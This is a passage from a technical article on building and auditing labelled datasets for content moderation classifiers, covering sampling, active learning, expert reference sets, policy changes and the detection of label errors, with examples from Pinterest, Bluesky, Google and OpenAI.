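The similar posts are more useful for finding out why a system misses unsafe content. Singh and colleagues applied Bluesky's published rules for automatic labels to 336 similar, unlabelled image posts. The rules gave no label to 289, and annotators judged 36 of those unsafe. In 22 cases, the image classifier had detected something relevant but scored it below the threshold. In the other 14, it had given high scores to features, such as suggestive poses, that none of the rules used. However, a search for similar posts cannot find a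 violation unlike anything Bluesky has already labelled.

### What 27 violations can show

The random sample is the only one of the four that can measure recall on ordinary traffic, and it contains just 27 violations. If a classifier catches 18 of them, its recall is 0.67, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.81. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either way, the researchers would need about 340 violations, and so about 12,600 random posts. The prevalence is also uncertain, with an interval from about 1.9% to 3.9%.

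The published figures for Bluesky's own recall also conflict. Bluesky had labelled six of the random posts (0.6%), and the annotators judged all six unsafe. Its recall should therefore be 6 out of 27 unsafe posts, or 0.22, as Singh and colleagues report. Majumdar and colleagues give 0.12 when they compare Bluesky with AI models.

The lower figure fits a smaller sample. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that Bluesky flagged 0.3% of posts and the annotators flagged 2.4%, and its other percentages match a total of 988 posts. Bluesky would then have labelled three of 24 unsafe posts, a recall of 0.125. Majumdar and colleagues did not test the models on video, so the 12 missing posts were probably videos, including three that Bluesky had correctly labelled.

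The choice of sample affects the paper's main comparison. The paper's best model has an F1 of 0.60, nearly three times Bluesky's 0.22, but Bluesky's F1 would rise to 0.36 on all 1,000 posts. The model would probably still be ahead, though nobody has measured its performance on the videos. Bluesky's recall is also very uncertain on both samples. It is six in 27 on all the posts, with an interval of about 0.11 to 0.41, and three in 24 on the smaller sample, with an interval of about 0.04 to 0.31.

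### Letting the classifier choose what people label

Random samples are essential for measurement but an inefficient way to collect training examples. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.04% for self-harm, which means people would have to label about 250,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 examples. Developers therefore often use active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next.

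In OpenAI's 2022 moderation system, an early and well-documented case, the team scored a large random batch of real traffic with the latest version of the classifier. It then chose some items for labelling at random, some with high scores because they were probably violations, and some with scores near 0.5 because the classifier's predictions were least certain there. It also adjusted the selection so that no one kind of traffic would dominate. A group with 100 times as many items as another had only about ten times as much weight.

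Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling over three rounds, labelling about 2,000 items in each. About 40% of the items that active learning selected were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the active learning items and 0.03% of the random ones, which in a batch of 2,000 means about 13 examples instead of one or none. The classifier also improved more with active learning than with random sampling in every category.

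The main risk is that the classifier's own mistakes limit which violations get labelled. A violation it scores at 0.02 is neither high-scoring nor near 0.5, so only the random part of the selection can include it. Reviewers are also likely to disagree on many of the items near 0.5, so those labels need more care.

The selection also changes the classifier's scores, because violations are much more common among the selected items than in real traffic. If a developer trained a classifier only on these items, and the violating and harmless items were otherwise typical of their kind, an item in real traffic that scored 0.5 would have only about a 5% chance of violating policy. The developer would have to reweight the training examples or reset the threshold.

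Gao and colleagues tested a way to limit these distortions, using six months of Pinterest data. For each monthly update, their system proposed a training batch that mixed representative, uncertain and recent items. It changed the mix if the share of low-quality items or the spread of scores differed too much from real traffic. When the model passed the lower-scoring half of the items, it missed an average of 13.3% of the low-quality ones, compared with 17.7% after training on representative batches alone. The test was offline, so it does not show how the updates would have worked in live use.

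### Searching outward from known violations

Searching for banned words is an older way to find violations. As *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains, a dataset limited to tweets with known hate words contains no hateful tweets without them. Even a dataset that combined word searches with random sampling had only about ten hateful tweets without a known hate word for every 100 with one. A classifier trained on this kind of data may learn to detect the words rather than hate speech.

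Google's advertising team faced a similar problem with its filters, so Kumar and colleagues sampled both advertisements that users had seen and advertisements that existing systems had rejected. Training only on advertisements that users had seen would have included few of the offensive ones that the old filters already caught, and the new classifier might have let those through if the filters changed. Rejected advertisements alone would have left out the ones that the filters missed. But the mixture does not have the same proportions as real traffic, so precision measured on it needs the same reweighting as in a balanced test.

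Offensive examples were still very rare, so the team searched for more:

1. People labelled a small initial set of offensive advertisements.
2. The team built a network that linked advertisements with similar images or similar landing pages.
3. An algorithm spread the "offensive" label from the initial set along the links, more strongly where advertisements were more alike.
4. The team used the advertisements with the highest resulting scores to find borderline pairs of search query and advertisement, from both the shown and the rejected groups.

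People then labelled several thousand of these pairs to train the large teacher model, and the teacher labelled millions more for the student. The pairs need a separate labelling step because an advertisement can be offensive for one query and harmless for another. This search finds new wording around familiar images, but it misses offensive advertisements that have no link to a known one. Any errors in the teacher's labels also pass to the student.

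Before this, the team had tried oversampling, which means showing the classifier its few offensive examples more often. It helped only slightly and often amplified labelling errors. If an engineer repeats every example labelled offensive 20 times, a harmless advertisement mislabelled as offensive also appears 20 times.

### Near-identical pairs and invented examples

Selection can also teach a classifier to rely on the wrong feature. An early version of OpenAI's classifier sometimes flagged the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were labelled undesired. Even if all 21 labels were right, the data had too few harmless sentences about immigrants.

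One remedy is to add pairs of examples that are nearly the same but have opposite labels. Markov and colleagues filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The sentences about people were hateful and those about objects were not, so neither an insult nor the word "black" was enough to decide the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to a classifier for AI conversations. Its training pairs keep the same sensitive topic, such as malware or chlorine gas, and change only the user's intent. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. The researchers checked more than 1,500 pairs by hand and found that such pairs helped small classifiers learn from fewer examples.

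Whoever designs the pairs may get the policy wrong. If a policy forbids instructions for making chlorine gas regardless of the reason for asking, a pair that labels a student's request "safe" teaches the classifier an exception that does not exist. An edited image may also contain traces of the editing, which a classifier could learn to recognise instead of the unsafe feature. Pairs also contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples by design, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on real traffic.

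Language models can also write examples of rare violations. To start its self-harm category, OpenAI gave GPT-3 instructions that varied the narrator, the time of the event and the type of text, and told it not to use the phrase "self-harm". For other rare categories, OpenAI showed GPT-3 real examples and had people label the new texts, which improved the classifier. But performance fell when the team added a much larger set of generated texts and labelled each one based on the instructions or examples used to produce it. A model asked for a violation does not always write one, so some of those labels were probably wrong.

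Invented examples also differ from what people really write. Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic. They tested all three on real traffic. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (essentially average precision) for four of the eight categories.

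| Category | Public examples | With synthetic examples | With real traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | .698 | .726 | .943 |
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | .165 | .093 | .443 |

The synthetic examples made the classifier better at detecting hate, which the templates were meant to address, but worse at detecting extremely graphic violence. Real traffic improved the classifier more than the synthetic examples did in every category except sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's users wrote much longer texts than those in the public datasets and often included several examples in a single prompt, so a classifier without real traffic was trained on little text that resembled the prompts it had to classify.

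## Building and maintaining an expert-labelled reference set

Experts can check thousands of verdicts but not the millions that a classifier may need for training. A platform can make the most of their time by having them label and adjudicate a small reference set (often called a "golden set" in the industry), then judging every other source of labels against it. Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest builds and maintains such a set, using adult content as their example. Pinterest accepts a high cost per label, and therefore a small set, so that the labels match the policy's intent and the items cover the range of content on the platform.

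### Settling the labels

Expert reviewers label the items in the reference set and settle disputed ones. They rank just below the policy's authors in Pinterest's pyramid of label sources. Pinterest treats their decisions as the truth, whereas the Dawid-Skene method estimates the truth from everybody's votes. This avoids the failure in the fireworks example, where four reviewers who didn't know a rule outvoted the one expert who did.

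The Bluesky dataset that Majumdar and colleagues used suggests how much adjudication a reference set may need. Its two annotators disagreed on 314 of about 4,000 posts, or 8%, including 120 of the unlabelled posts that resembled known violations and 163 of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. A third researcher had to settle all but 21 of these disagreements. Most of the disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts.

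Having two people label every item is expensive. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper check on a dataset from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Twenty senior moderators labelled 50,000 posts in five rounds. After each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to relabel unless agreement exceeded 95%. A round could therefore pass with almost 5% of its labels in dispute, or nearly 2,500 posts across the whole dataset.

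A platform could also let ordinary reviewers vote first and send experts mainly the items they disagree on. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert then relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. This approach only suits rules that ordinary reviewers understand, because if they all misread a rule in the same way, their votes won't split.

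### Choosing the items

Pinterest measures how much of the platform's content its reference set covers. One model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second model assigns that list to one of 256 clusters of similar images. Coverage is the share of clusters that have at least one item in the set.

Full coverage by this definition requires only 256 well-chosen items. A cluster of beach photographs counts as covered even if every example in the set is harmless, so the set may not test whether a reviewer can recognise a violation among such photographs. The clusters also depend on images alone, so two pins with the same picture and very different captions belong to the same cluster.

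A second measure compares the set's mix of clusters with that of live traffic. For each cluster, let p be its share of the reference set, q its share of live traffic and m the average of the two. The measure, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

½ × Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q ÷ m),

where Σ means adding up over all clusters. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no clusters in common. Suppose there were only three clusters, with 90%, 9% and 1% of live traffic, and the set took 40%, 30% and 30% of its items from them. The divergence would be 0.24.

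Pinterest deliberately includes more rare content and difficult cases in the set than users normally see, so it does not try to bring the divergence down to 0. The divergence is more useful as a warning that precision and accuracy will differ between the set and the platform.

To extend the set, Pinterest looks for items unlike those it already has:

1. It collects candidates from user reports and from the samples it uses to measure prevalence.
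2. It trains a model to predict, from an item's list of numbers, the probability that the item is already in the reference set.
3. It gives priority to candidates with a low probability, because they look least like the existing items, and sends them to experts.
4. It adds the labelled items, publishes a new version of the set and measures coverage again.

The prevalence samples help avoid the verification bias that would come from relying on reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest draws these samples every day from everything users have seen. Items with many views or high risk scores are more likely to be selected, but any item can enter the sample, even if no one has reported it.

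The search for unfamiliar items misses the same kind of content as the coverage measure. If people start advertising adult content by putting an innocent phrase on ordinary pictures, the search will rate the new pins as familiar and give them low priority. Someone who follows how users evade the rules would have to add them.

Results from Xiaohongshu support the preference for variety. Lu and colleagues built a classifier that searches a library of labelled posts for the 16 most similar to a new post, then labels the new post by a vote among those that are similar enough. They kept the library at 40,000 posts but varied the share that had near-duplicates in it. As this share rose from 0 to 75%, the average F1 across the labels fell from 83.8 to 69.5. A reference set has a different purpose, but near-duplicates add little information there too, and an expert has to spend time labelling each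 one.

### Reviewers and models on Pinterest's set

Tian and colleagues scored non-expert reviewers and several language models from 2024 and 2025 against the experts' labels for adult content. They reported each result only as a percentage-point difference from one non-expert reviewer's score, and did not publish the absolute scores, the size of the set or confidence intervals.

The differences contain enough information to estimate the absolute scores. If v is the share of items that violate the policy, accuracy changes by v times the change in recall, minus (1 − v) times the change in the false positive rate. For GPT-5 with a prompt designed to balance the two kinds of error, this gives

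0.9 = 13.5v − 16.5(1 − v),

so v is 0.58. The figures for the other models give almost the same answer. The changes in precision then fit only if the non-expert reviewer catches about 75% of violations and wrongly flags about 13% of harmless items. The last two columns of the table use these estimates.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Estimated recall | Estimated false positive rate |
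|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 13% |
| Majority of three non-experts | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 | 89% | 30% |
| GPT-5, prompt to limit false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 | 84% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 | 98% | 61% |

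The relative figures make GPT-5's errors look smaller than they are. GPT-5's false positive rate was 16.5 points higher than the reviewer's, which means it wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless items.

GPT-5's slight lead in accuracy depends on the high share of violations in the set, which is 58%. By the formula above, it would be less accurate than the reviewer on any set with fewer than 55% violations. If 1% of items were violations and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5 would be about 16 percentage points less accurate. Harmless items on the platform are probably easier than those in the set, which would narrow the gap. But with 1% violations, GPT-5 would still be less accurate if it wrongly flagged even 0.2 percentage points more of the harmless items than the reviewer did.

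Even on this set, a lead of 0.9 points may be due to chance. If the set had 1,000 items, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

If three reviewers with these error rates made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 80% to about 89%. The actual gain was only 3.6 points, so the reviewers must often have been wrong about the same items. Some items may be hard, or the reviewers may share a misreading of the policy. Pinterest could find out which by having its experts look at the items that all three got wrong.

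Dobi and colleagues say Pinterest's labelling model performs "on par with human review", with accuracy within about 3.2% and F1 within about 0.5% of a human reviewer's. These figures match GPT-4.1's results on the reference set, where its F1 was 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's but its false positive rate was 20 points higher. The F1 scores are close only because GPT-4.1's higher recall makes up for its lower precision.

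Pinterest also uses the set to improve prompts. An engineer can reword a prompt, test it and see at once whether the score has improved. Tian and colleagues suggest setting a target in advance, such as an informedness 5% above that of a non-expert reviewer. Informedness is recall minus the false positive rate, so the reviewer's is about 0.62. None of the models reached the reviewer's level, but the majority vote of three exceeded it by 6.8 points.

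If an engineer tries 50 prompts on the same items and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be partly luck, and its wording may suit those items better than others. The engineer could avoid this by developing and choosing the prompt on one part of the set and testing the final version on the rest.

### When the policy changes

Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of the policy. It never alters a published version of the reference set, and publishes a new one when it adds or relabels items. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a public benchmark for models that moderate images and text, similarly gets a new version after any substantive change to its labels, examples or scoring code, so that results remain comparable. At Pinterest, new items are likely to be unusual, so an unchanged model could score 85% on one version and 82% on the next.

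When the policy itself changes, Pinterest's experts relabel the existing items under the new rules. Each item then has an old label and a new one, and a comparison of the two shows what the change does before any reviewer or model starts to apply it. A set of 1,000 items might give this result:

| | New policy: violates | New policy: does not violate |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy: violates | 520 | 60 |
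| Old policy: does not violate | 20 | 400 |

The new policy changes the verdict on 80 items, or 8% of the reference set, and is mostly more lenient. If its writers meant only to relax the rules, they would want to look at the 20 items that have become violations, because the new wording may forbid something by accident. The 8% figure does not apply to live content, because difficult cases are more common in the reference set.

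Some of the 80 changes may also have nothing to do with the policy, because experts sometimes disagree with one another or with their own earlier labels. Pinterest could estimate how many by asking them to relabel a sample under the old policy. If 3% of those labels changed, about 30 of the 80 changes could be due to ordinary inconsistency.

Pinterest then scores every reviewer and model again, using only the new labels. This can miss a model that has become worse at applying the rules that have not changed, although Tian and colleagues argue that a lower overall score would reveal the problem. In the example, a model that applied the old policy perfectly would get 920 of the 1,000 items right under the new one. If engineers then rewrote its prompt, and it got 70 of the 80 changed items right but made 40 new mistakes on the other 920, its accuracy would rise from 92% to 95%. Scoring the changed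 and unchanged items separately would reveal the new mistakes.

Xiaohongshu's dataset is a public example of how many labels a policy change can alter. It concerns posts that set men and women against each other, which moderators sort into four levels of risk. Experts simulated a policy change by writing four exemptions, including one for harmless personal feelings, such as regret over a missed relationship, and one for factual discussion of a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts.

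Lu and colleagues tested several classifiers before and after the change. For a language model fine-tuned on the task, average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and average recall from 76.6% to 65.6%. The posts were the same, so the fall came from the labels. The voting classifier lost less than two points on either measure, but it had the advantage of revised labels in its library, while the fine-tuned model seems not to have been retrained.

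Relabelling a library of 40,000 posts takes far more work than relabelling a small reference set. Xiaohongshu therefore uses keywords and a few representative examples to search for posts that a policy change might affect, and moderators check only those. Posts that the search misses keep their old labels. Pinterest avoids this gap by relabelling its whole reference set, which is practical when the set is small.

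### Changing content and a changing system

Pinterest now uses a language model instead of three human reviewers to measure how much of what users see violates its policies. Tian and colleagues report that this costs less than a thirtieth as much. But a small change in the model's errors can look like a change in the platform's content. Suppose 1% of views go to violating items, and the model flags 90% of violations and 2% of harmless items. The estimated prevalence will be 2.9%. If the false positive rate rises to 2.5%, the estimate will rise to 3.4%, although users are seeing no more violations.

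If a platform knows the model's recall r and false positive rate f, it can correct the measured prevalence with the formula (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f). In the example, this turns 2.9% back into 1%. When violations are rare, a small error in f can greatly distort the result. If the platform believed f was 2.5% when it was really 2%, the formula would give only about 0.4%. Dobi and colleagues say Pinterest prefers to report the simpler, uncorrected figure and monitor the two error rates.

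The company uses its reference set for two tests, which detect different problems.

| | Test for changing content | Test for a changing system |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The newest ones in each version | A fixed older version |
| Model and prompt | Those now in use | The same as in the original test |
| What a lower score suggests | The model handles new kinds of content badly | A bug, a change in other software or random variation in the model's answers |

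In the first test, the new items may be harder because Pinterest chose them for being unlike the old ones, rather than because content has changed. Human reviewers' scores on the same items would help separate these explanations. If reviewers and the model both do worse on the new items, those items are probably just more difficult.

The second test requires knowing how much a score varies when nothing has changed. Lu and colleagues had several recent models summarise the same 5,000 posts five times with the same prompt, and used each summary to look up similar labelled posts. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the five closest matches differed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones, but the standard deviations of precision and recall across runs were less than half a point. On a test of that size, a fall of two points would therefore suggest a fault in the system. Scores on a smaller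 set would vary more.

Dobi and colleagues describe further precautions at Pinterest. The company does not start a new measurement until the model and prompt reach a minimum score on expert labels. People then check a random sample of each day's items, and Pinterest stays on a fixed version of the model when its supplier allows it. It records which versions of the model, prompt and policy produced each label, and from time to time it relabels older data so that figures from different periods are comparable.

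These checks work less well if the experts gradually change how they interpret an unchanged policy. They would then label new items by a different standard from old ones, and a model could appear to get worse when only the experts' interpretation had changed. Asking experts to relabel a few old items without seeing the original verdicts would reveal the change.

### What expert labels cost

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta obtains expert labels. Policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard. Policy teams then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. These labels often need several rounds of feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks.

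Expanding the set from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold. At 300 labels a week, for example, 3,000 labels would take ten weeks, plus time for training and any corrections. If the policy changed before the set was complete, some of the labels would already be out of date.

Crowd workers and language models can label comments for much less than experts. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, crowd labels cost about eight cents each and GPT-5.2 labels about a tenth of a cent. Whether expert labels are worth their price depends partly on how many a platform needs.

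### Google's experiment with a few hundred labels

Krause and Chang report that a few hundred expert labels can do better than about 100,000 crowd labels. They trained two small language models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on the easier and the harder of their two advertising tasks. Using clickbait as an example, they describe this method for choosing what the experts label:

1. A language model that has not yet learned the task from training examples labels a large collection of advertisements as clickbait or harmless, following a written description.
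2. The system groups the advertisements in each class into clusters and looks for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a harmless one.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels. If there are too many for the experts, it favours pairs that represent a larger part of the collection.
4. Experts label the pairs. Some of their labels go into training the model and the rest into testing it.
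5. The improved model labels the collection again, and the process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

All the models stopped improving before they reached the experts' level. By then, they had trained on about 400 to 450 examples over six rounds for the easier task, and about 250 over five rounds for the harder one. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

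| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | .24 | .25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | .13 | .13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | .36 | .56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | .23 | .38 |

The larger model improved by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one. The smaller model hardly improved, though it did as well with a few hundred examples as with 100,000. Krause and Chang describe the reduction in examples as three orders of magnitude, but going from 100,000 to between 250 and 450 is a factor of 220 to 400. The "10,000x" in their title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which they give no detailed results.

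The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that one expert label is worth hundreds of crowd labels. Experts replaced crowd workers, borderline pairs replaced a much broader collection, and the share of positive examples, such as clickbait, rose from about 5% to about 40%. The expert-trained models also went through several rounds of training, with examples chosen partly based on their earlier mistakes.

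They also had an advantage in the test, because its items came from the same selection of borderline pairs as their training examples, with the same high share of positives. A model trained on data with 5% positives will tend to give lower scores, so it may flag too few items in such a test. Lowering its threshold might have removed part of this disadvantage. The test was also small, with about 150 items on the harder task, so each kappa has a margin of error of roughly .15, as large as the improvement.

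Other studies have tested some of these changes separately. Liu and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed only the selection. A model trained on the 61 examples for which its repeated answers had disagreed did about as well as when it was trained on all 677. Hakimi and colleagues tried four methods of selecting comments, but found none reliably better than choosing at random. Their comments had already passed through a filter for immigration, so even a random choice produced many useful examples. Clickbait is much rarer among Google's advertisements, so selection has more room to improve on random choice there.

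In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) also found that how posts were selected for human labelling had a limited effect. They compared five selection methods when adapting a classifier from one hate speech dataset to another. The method mattered less than whether the classifier also learned from labels produced by a language model, especially when there were few human labels.

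The balance of labels can by itself have a large effect on a classifier's performance. When Lu and colleagues changed the ratio of the most to the least common label in their library from 1:1 to 8:1, keeping the total number of posts the same, the average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.3. The ratio was about 19:1 in Google's crowd data and about 1.5:1 in its expert data. A classifier that works by voting may be more sensitive to imbalance than a fine-tuned model, but balance could explain a good part of Google's result.

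Crowd workers had also labelled the borderline advertisements, because Krause and Chang used those items to measure how well the crowd agreed with the experts. Google could therefore have made a more informative comparison by training the models on the same few hundred items with the crowd's labels. This would have kept the selection and number of examples the same, and the share of violations nearly the same. Krause and Chang report no such comparison, so a company that can afford only one of these changes cannot tell whether to hire experts, look for borderline examples or collect more violations.

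## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Most companies have far more labels than their experts could have produced, and some of those labels are wrong. Companies need to find the wrong ones without checking every label. The four main ways to do this are listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Posts that experts have already labelled go into reviewers' queues unannounced | Mistakes on kinds of post that the experts have not labelled |
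| Blind second review | Experts relabel a random sample without seeing the recorded labels | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |
| Model-based detection | A model picks out labels that look wrong, and people check them | Errors that the model shares |
| Full relabelling | Experts relabel the whole dataset | The experts' own mistakes |

Testing reviewers on posts with known answers takes little extra work because the expert labels already exist, but it doesn't check the labels already in the dataset. The results are also imprecise. If a reviewer gets four of 50 such posts wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, which is precise enough to identify a very careless reviewer but not to rank good ones.

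Relabelling every example is realistic only for small datasets. At 300 labels a week, roughly the pace of Meta's expert reviewers, 100,000 labels would take more than six years.

### What a random sample of 400 labels shows

Suppose experts relabel 400 randomly chosen posts from a dataset of 100,000 and find 24 wrong labels. The estimated error rate e is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%. With n for the number of labels checked, the usual 95% interval is

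e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) ÷ n).

This gives 6% ± 2.3%, so the dataset probably contains between 3,700 and 8,300 wrong labels. A sample of 400 would be about as precise for a dataset of ten million. Halving the margin of error would take a sample of 1,600.

The experts should not see the recorded label, because it might sway them. Some of the 24 differences may be expert mistakes, so a second expert should decide which label is correct in each case.

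When violations are rare, a single error rate hides a lot. If only 1% of the labels are "violates", a random 400 will include about four of them. The company could instead check 200 labels of each kind. Suppose 30 of the 200 "violates" labels turn out to be wrong, and two of the 200 "does not violate" labels. The overall error rate is then

0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.14%.

Of the 1,000 posts labelled "violates", about 150 are harmless. The two errors in the other group correspond to about 990 missed violations, more than the 850 that reviewers caught. But an estimate based on two errors is very uncertain. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a range of about 270 to 3,500 missed violations. People need some help deciding where to look for them.

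### Confident learning on ten posts

Confident learning is a widely used way to find suspicious labels with a model. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, describe the procedure and credit it to Northcutt and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Divide the posts into several parts, called folds. Train a model on all but one fold, have it score the fold left out, and repeat until every post has a score. These scores are called out-of-fold. The model that scores a post has never seen that post's label, so it cannot have memorised it.
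2. For each label, take the posts that have it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count each post under the label whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches both, use the more probable label. If it reaches neither, leave it out.
4. Treat posts counted under a different label from the recorded one as suspects. Rank them by the probability of their recorded label, lowest first.

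A real dataset would have thousands of posts, but ten are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Post | Recorded label | Probability of "violates" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violates | .70 | Violates |
| B | Violates | .55 | Violates |
| C | Violates | .50 | Violates |
| D | Violates | .05 | **Does not violate** |
| E | Does not violate | .02 | Does not violate |
| F | Does not violate | .02 | Does not violate |
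| G | Does not violate | .03 | Does not violate |
| H | Does not violate | .05 | Does not violate |
| I | Does not violate | .30 | Neither |
| J | Does not violate | .48 | **Violates** |

The threshold for "violates" is the average of .70, .55, .50 and .05, which is .45. The six other posts have an average probability of .85 for "does not violate", so that is the second threshold. The counts form a matrix:

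| | Counted as "violates" | Counted as "does not violate" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "violates" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "does not violate" | 1 | 4 |

D and J are suspected of having wrong labels. D ranks first because the model assigns its recorded label a probability of .05, compared with .52 for J.

Post J shows why each label needs its own threshold. The model gives J a .48 probability of violating, so a cut-off of .5 would not pick it out. But this model gives low probabilities of violation in general, averaging only .45 even for posts labelled "violates", so .48 is relatively high.

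The matrix also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Five of the six posts labelled "does not violate" were counted, and one of those five is a suspect. At that rate, 1.2 of the six labels would be wrong. Adding D brings the estimate to 2.2 wrong labels in ten.

### A comparison with dataset cartography

Dataset cartography finds possible labelling errors by tracking a single model during training. After each pass through the training data, the method records the probability that the model assigns to each example's given label. The average over all passes is called confidence, and the standard deviation is called variability. If both are low, the label's probability stayed low throughout training, and the label may be wrong.

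Shevchenko and Bruches compared the two methods on three Russian datasets: forum messages labelled by emotion, sentences labelled as acceptable Russian or not, and sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first. They removed the suspicious examples, retrained the model and measured the change in F1, averaged over the labels. As a control, they also removed the same number of examples at random. The last two columns are in percentage points.

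| Dataset and training examples | Method | Examples removed | Change in F1 from removing suspects | Advantage over random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 49,123 | Confident learning | 3.8% | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| Emotions, 49,123 | Cartography | 9.3% | −0.93 | +0.23 |
| Acceptability, 8,524 | Confident learning | 18.4% | −3.73 | +1.66 |
| Acceptability, 8,524 | Cartography | 14.5% | −1.97 | +1.41 |
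| Sentence pairs, 2,337 | Confident learning | 35.5% | +1.34 | +13.48 |
| Sentence pairs, 2,337 | Cartography | 11.0% | −0.03 | +5.90 |

In five of the six cases, the model did no better without the suspicious examples. The one gain was 1.34 points, or about four items in a test set of roughly 290, and each experiment was run only once. Removing suspicious examples usually hurt the model less than removing examples at random, so the methods seem to pick out less useful examples. Shevchenko and Bruches report that this held for every dataset, but on the emotion data, confident learning did slightly worse than random removal.

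Nobody checked the suspect labels by hand, so the experiment cannot show how many were wrong. The test labels probably contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a model trained on cleaner data could have correct predictions marked as errors.

The paper recommends cartography as the method that needs less compute, because it trains one model instead of four. In this experiment, the two methods needed about the same amount. Training four models for three passes each over three-quarters of the data equals nine full passes, and cartography used ten.

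In the acceptability results, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed had the rarer label, "unacceptable", and the share was even higher among the examples cartography chose. Rare classes are hard for models to learn, so a correct label on an unusual example can look like a mistake. A moderation platform that deleted every example with a suspect label might lose many of its few examples of violations, so it would do better to send those examples to a reviewer.

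### Errors that the model has learned

Both methods assume that the model will assign a low probability to a wrong label. It won't if reviewers have made the same mistake often enough for the model to learn it.

In the earlier example of a policy on slurs, the classifier learned to score violations at .60 and posts that quote a slur to condemn it at .70. With 1,000 violations and 500 condemning posts, the threshold for "violates" is about .64.

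| Posts | Recorded label | Is the label correct? | Score | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 violations | Violates | Yes | .60 | No |
| 400 violations | Does not violate | No | .60 | No |
| 350 condemnations | Violates | No | .70 | No |
| 150 condemnations | Does not violate | Yes | .70 | **Yes** |

Confident learning flags 150 labels as suspect, but all 150 are correct, and it misses all 750 wrong labels. If the company accepted its suggestions, every condemnation in the dataset would be labelled "violates".

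Scoring each post with a model that has not seen its label makes no difference, because the same misreading appears in every fold. Cartography has the same weakness, because the model learns the common wrong label more easily than the rarer correct one. Real data would be less clear-cut, but in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training penalties were also poor at exposing errors produced by rules.

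A model that was not trained on the reviewers' labels is more likely to detect mistakes the reviewers share. Several research teams have used such models, or their own classifiers, to choose which labels people should recheck.

### What reviewers found when they rechecked public datasets

Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, tested hate speech detectors on 1,592 reader comments from German online newspapers. Some of the labels looked wrong to them. One comment called someone a pig and urged readers to do as people in Bolivia had done. It was labelled "not hate speech", although the guidelines cover insults and threats.

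Four people who had worked on the original dataset rechecked 91 of the comments. Each disagreed with 16 to 26 of the recorded labels, but all four rejected the same label in only five cases. The four said they could not properly judge 18, 21, 42 and 45 of the comments from the text alone. In one comment in the dataset, the commenter denies that "they" are all drunk and then seems to reconsider. Without the article or the comment it answers, a reviewer can't tell who "they" are.

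Weber and colleagues used the five unanimous cases to estimate that 78 to 96 labels in the whole test set were wrong. That range is much too narrow. If the 91 comments were a random sample, a 90% interval would run from about 43 to 173.

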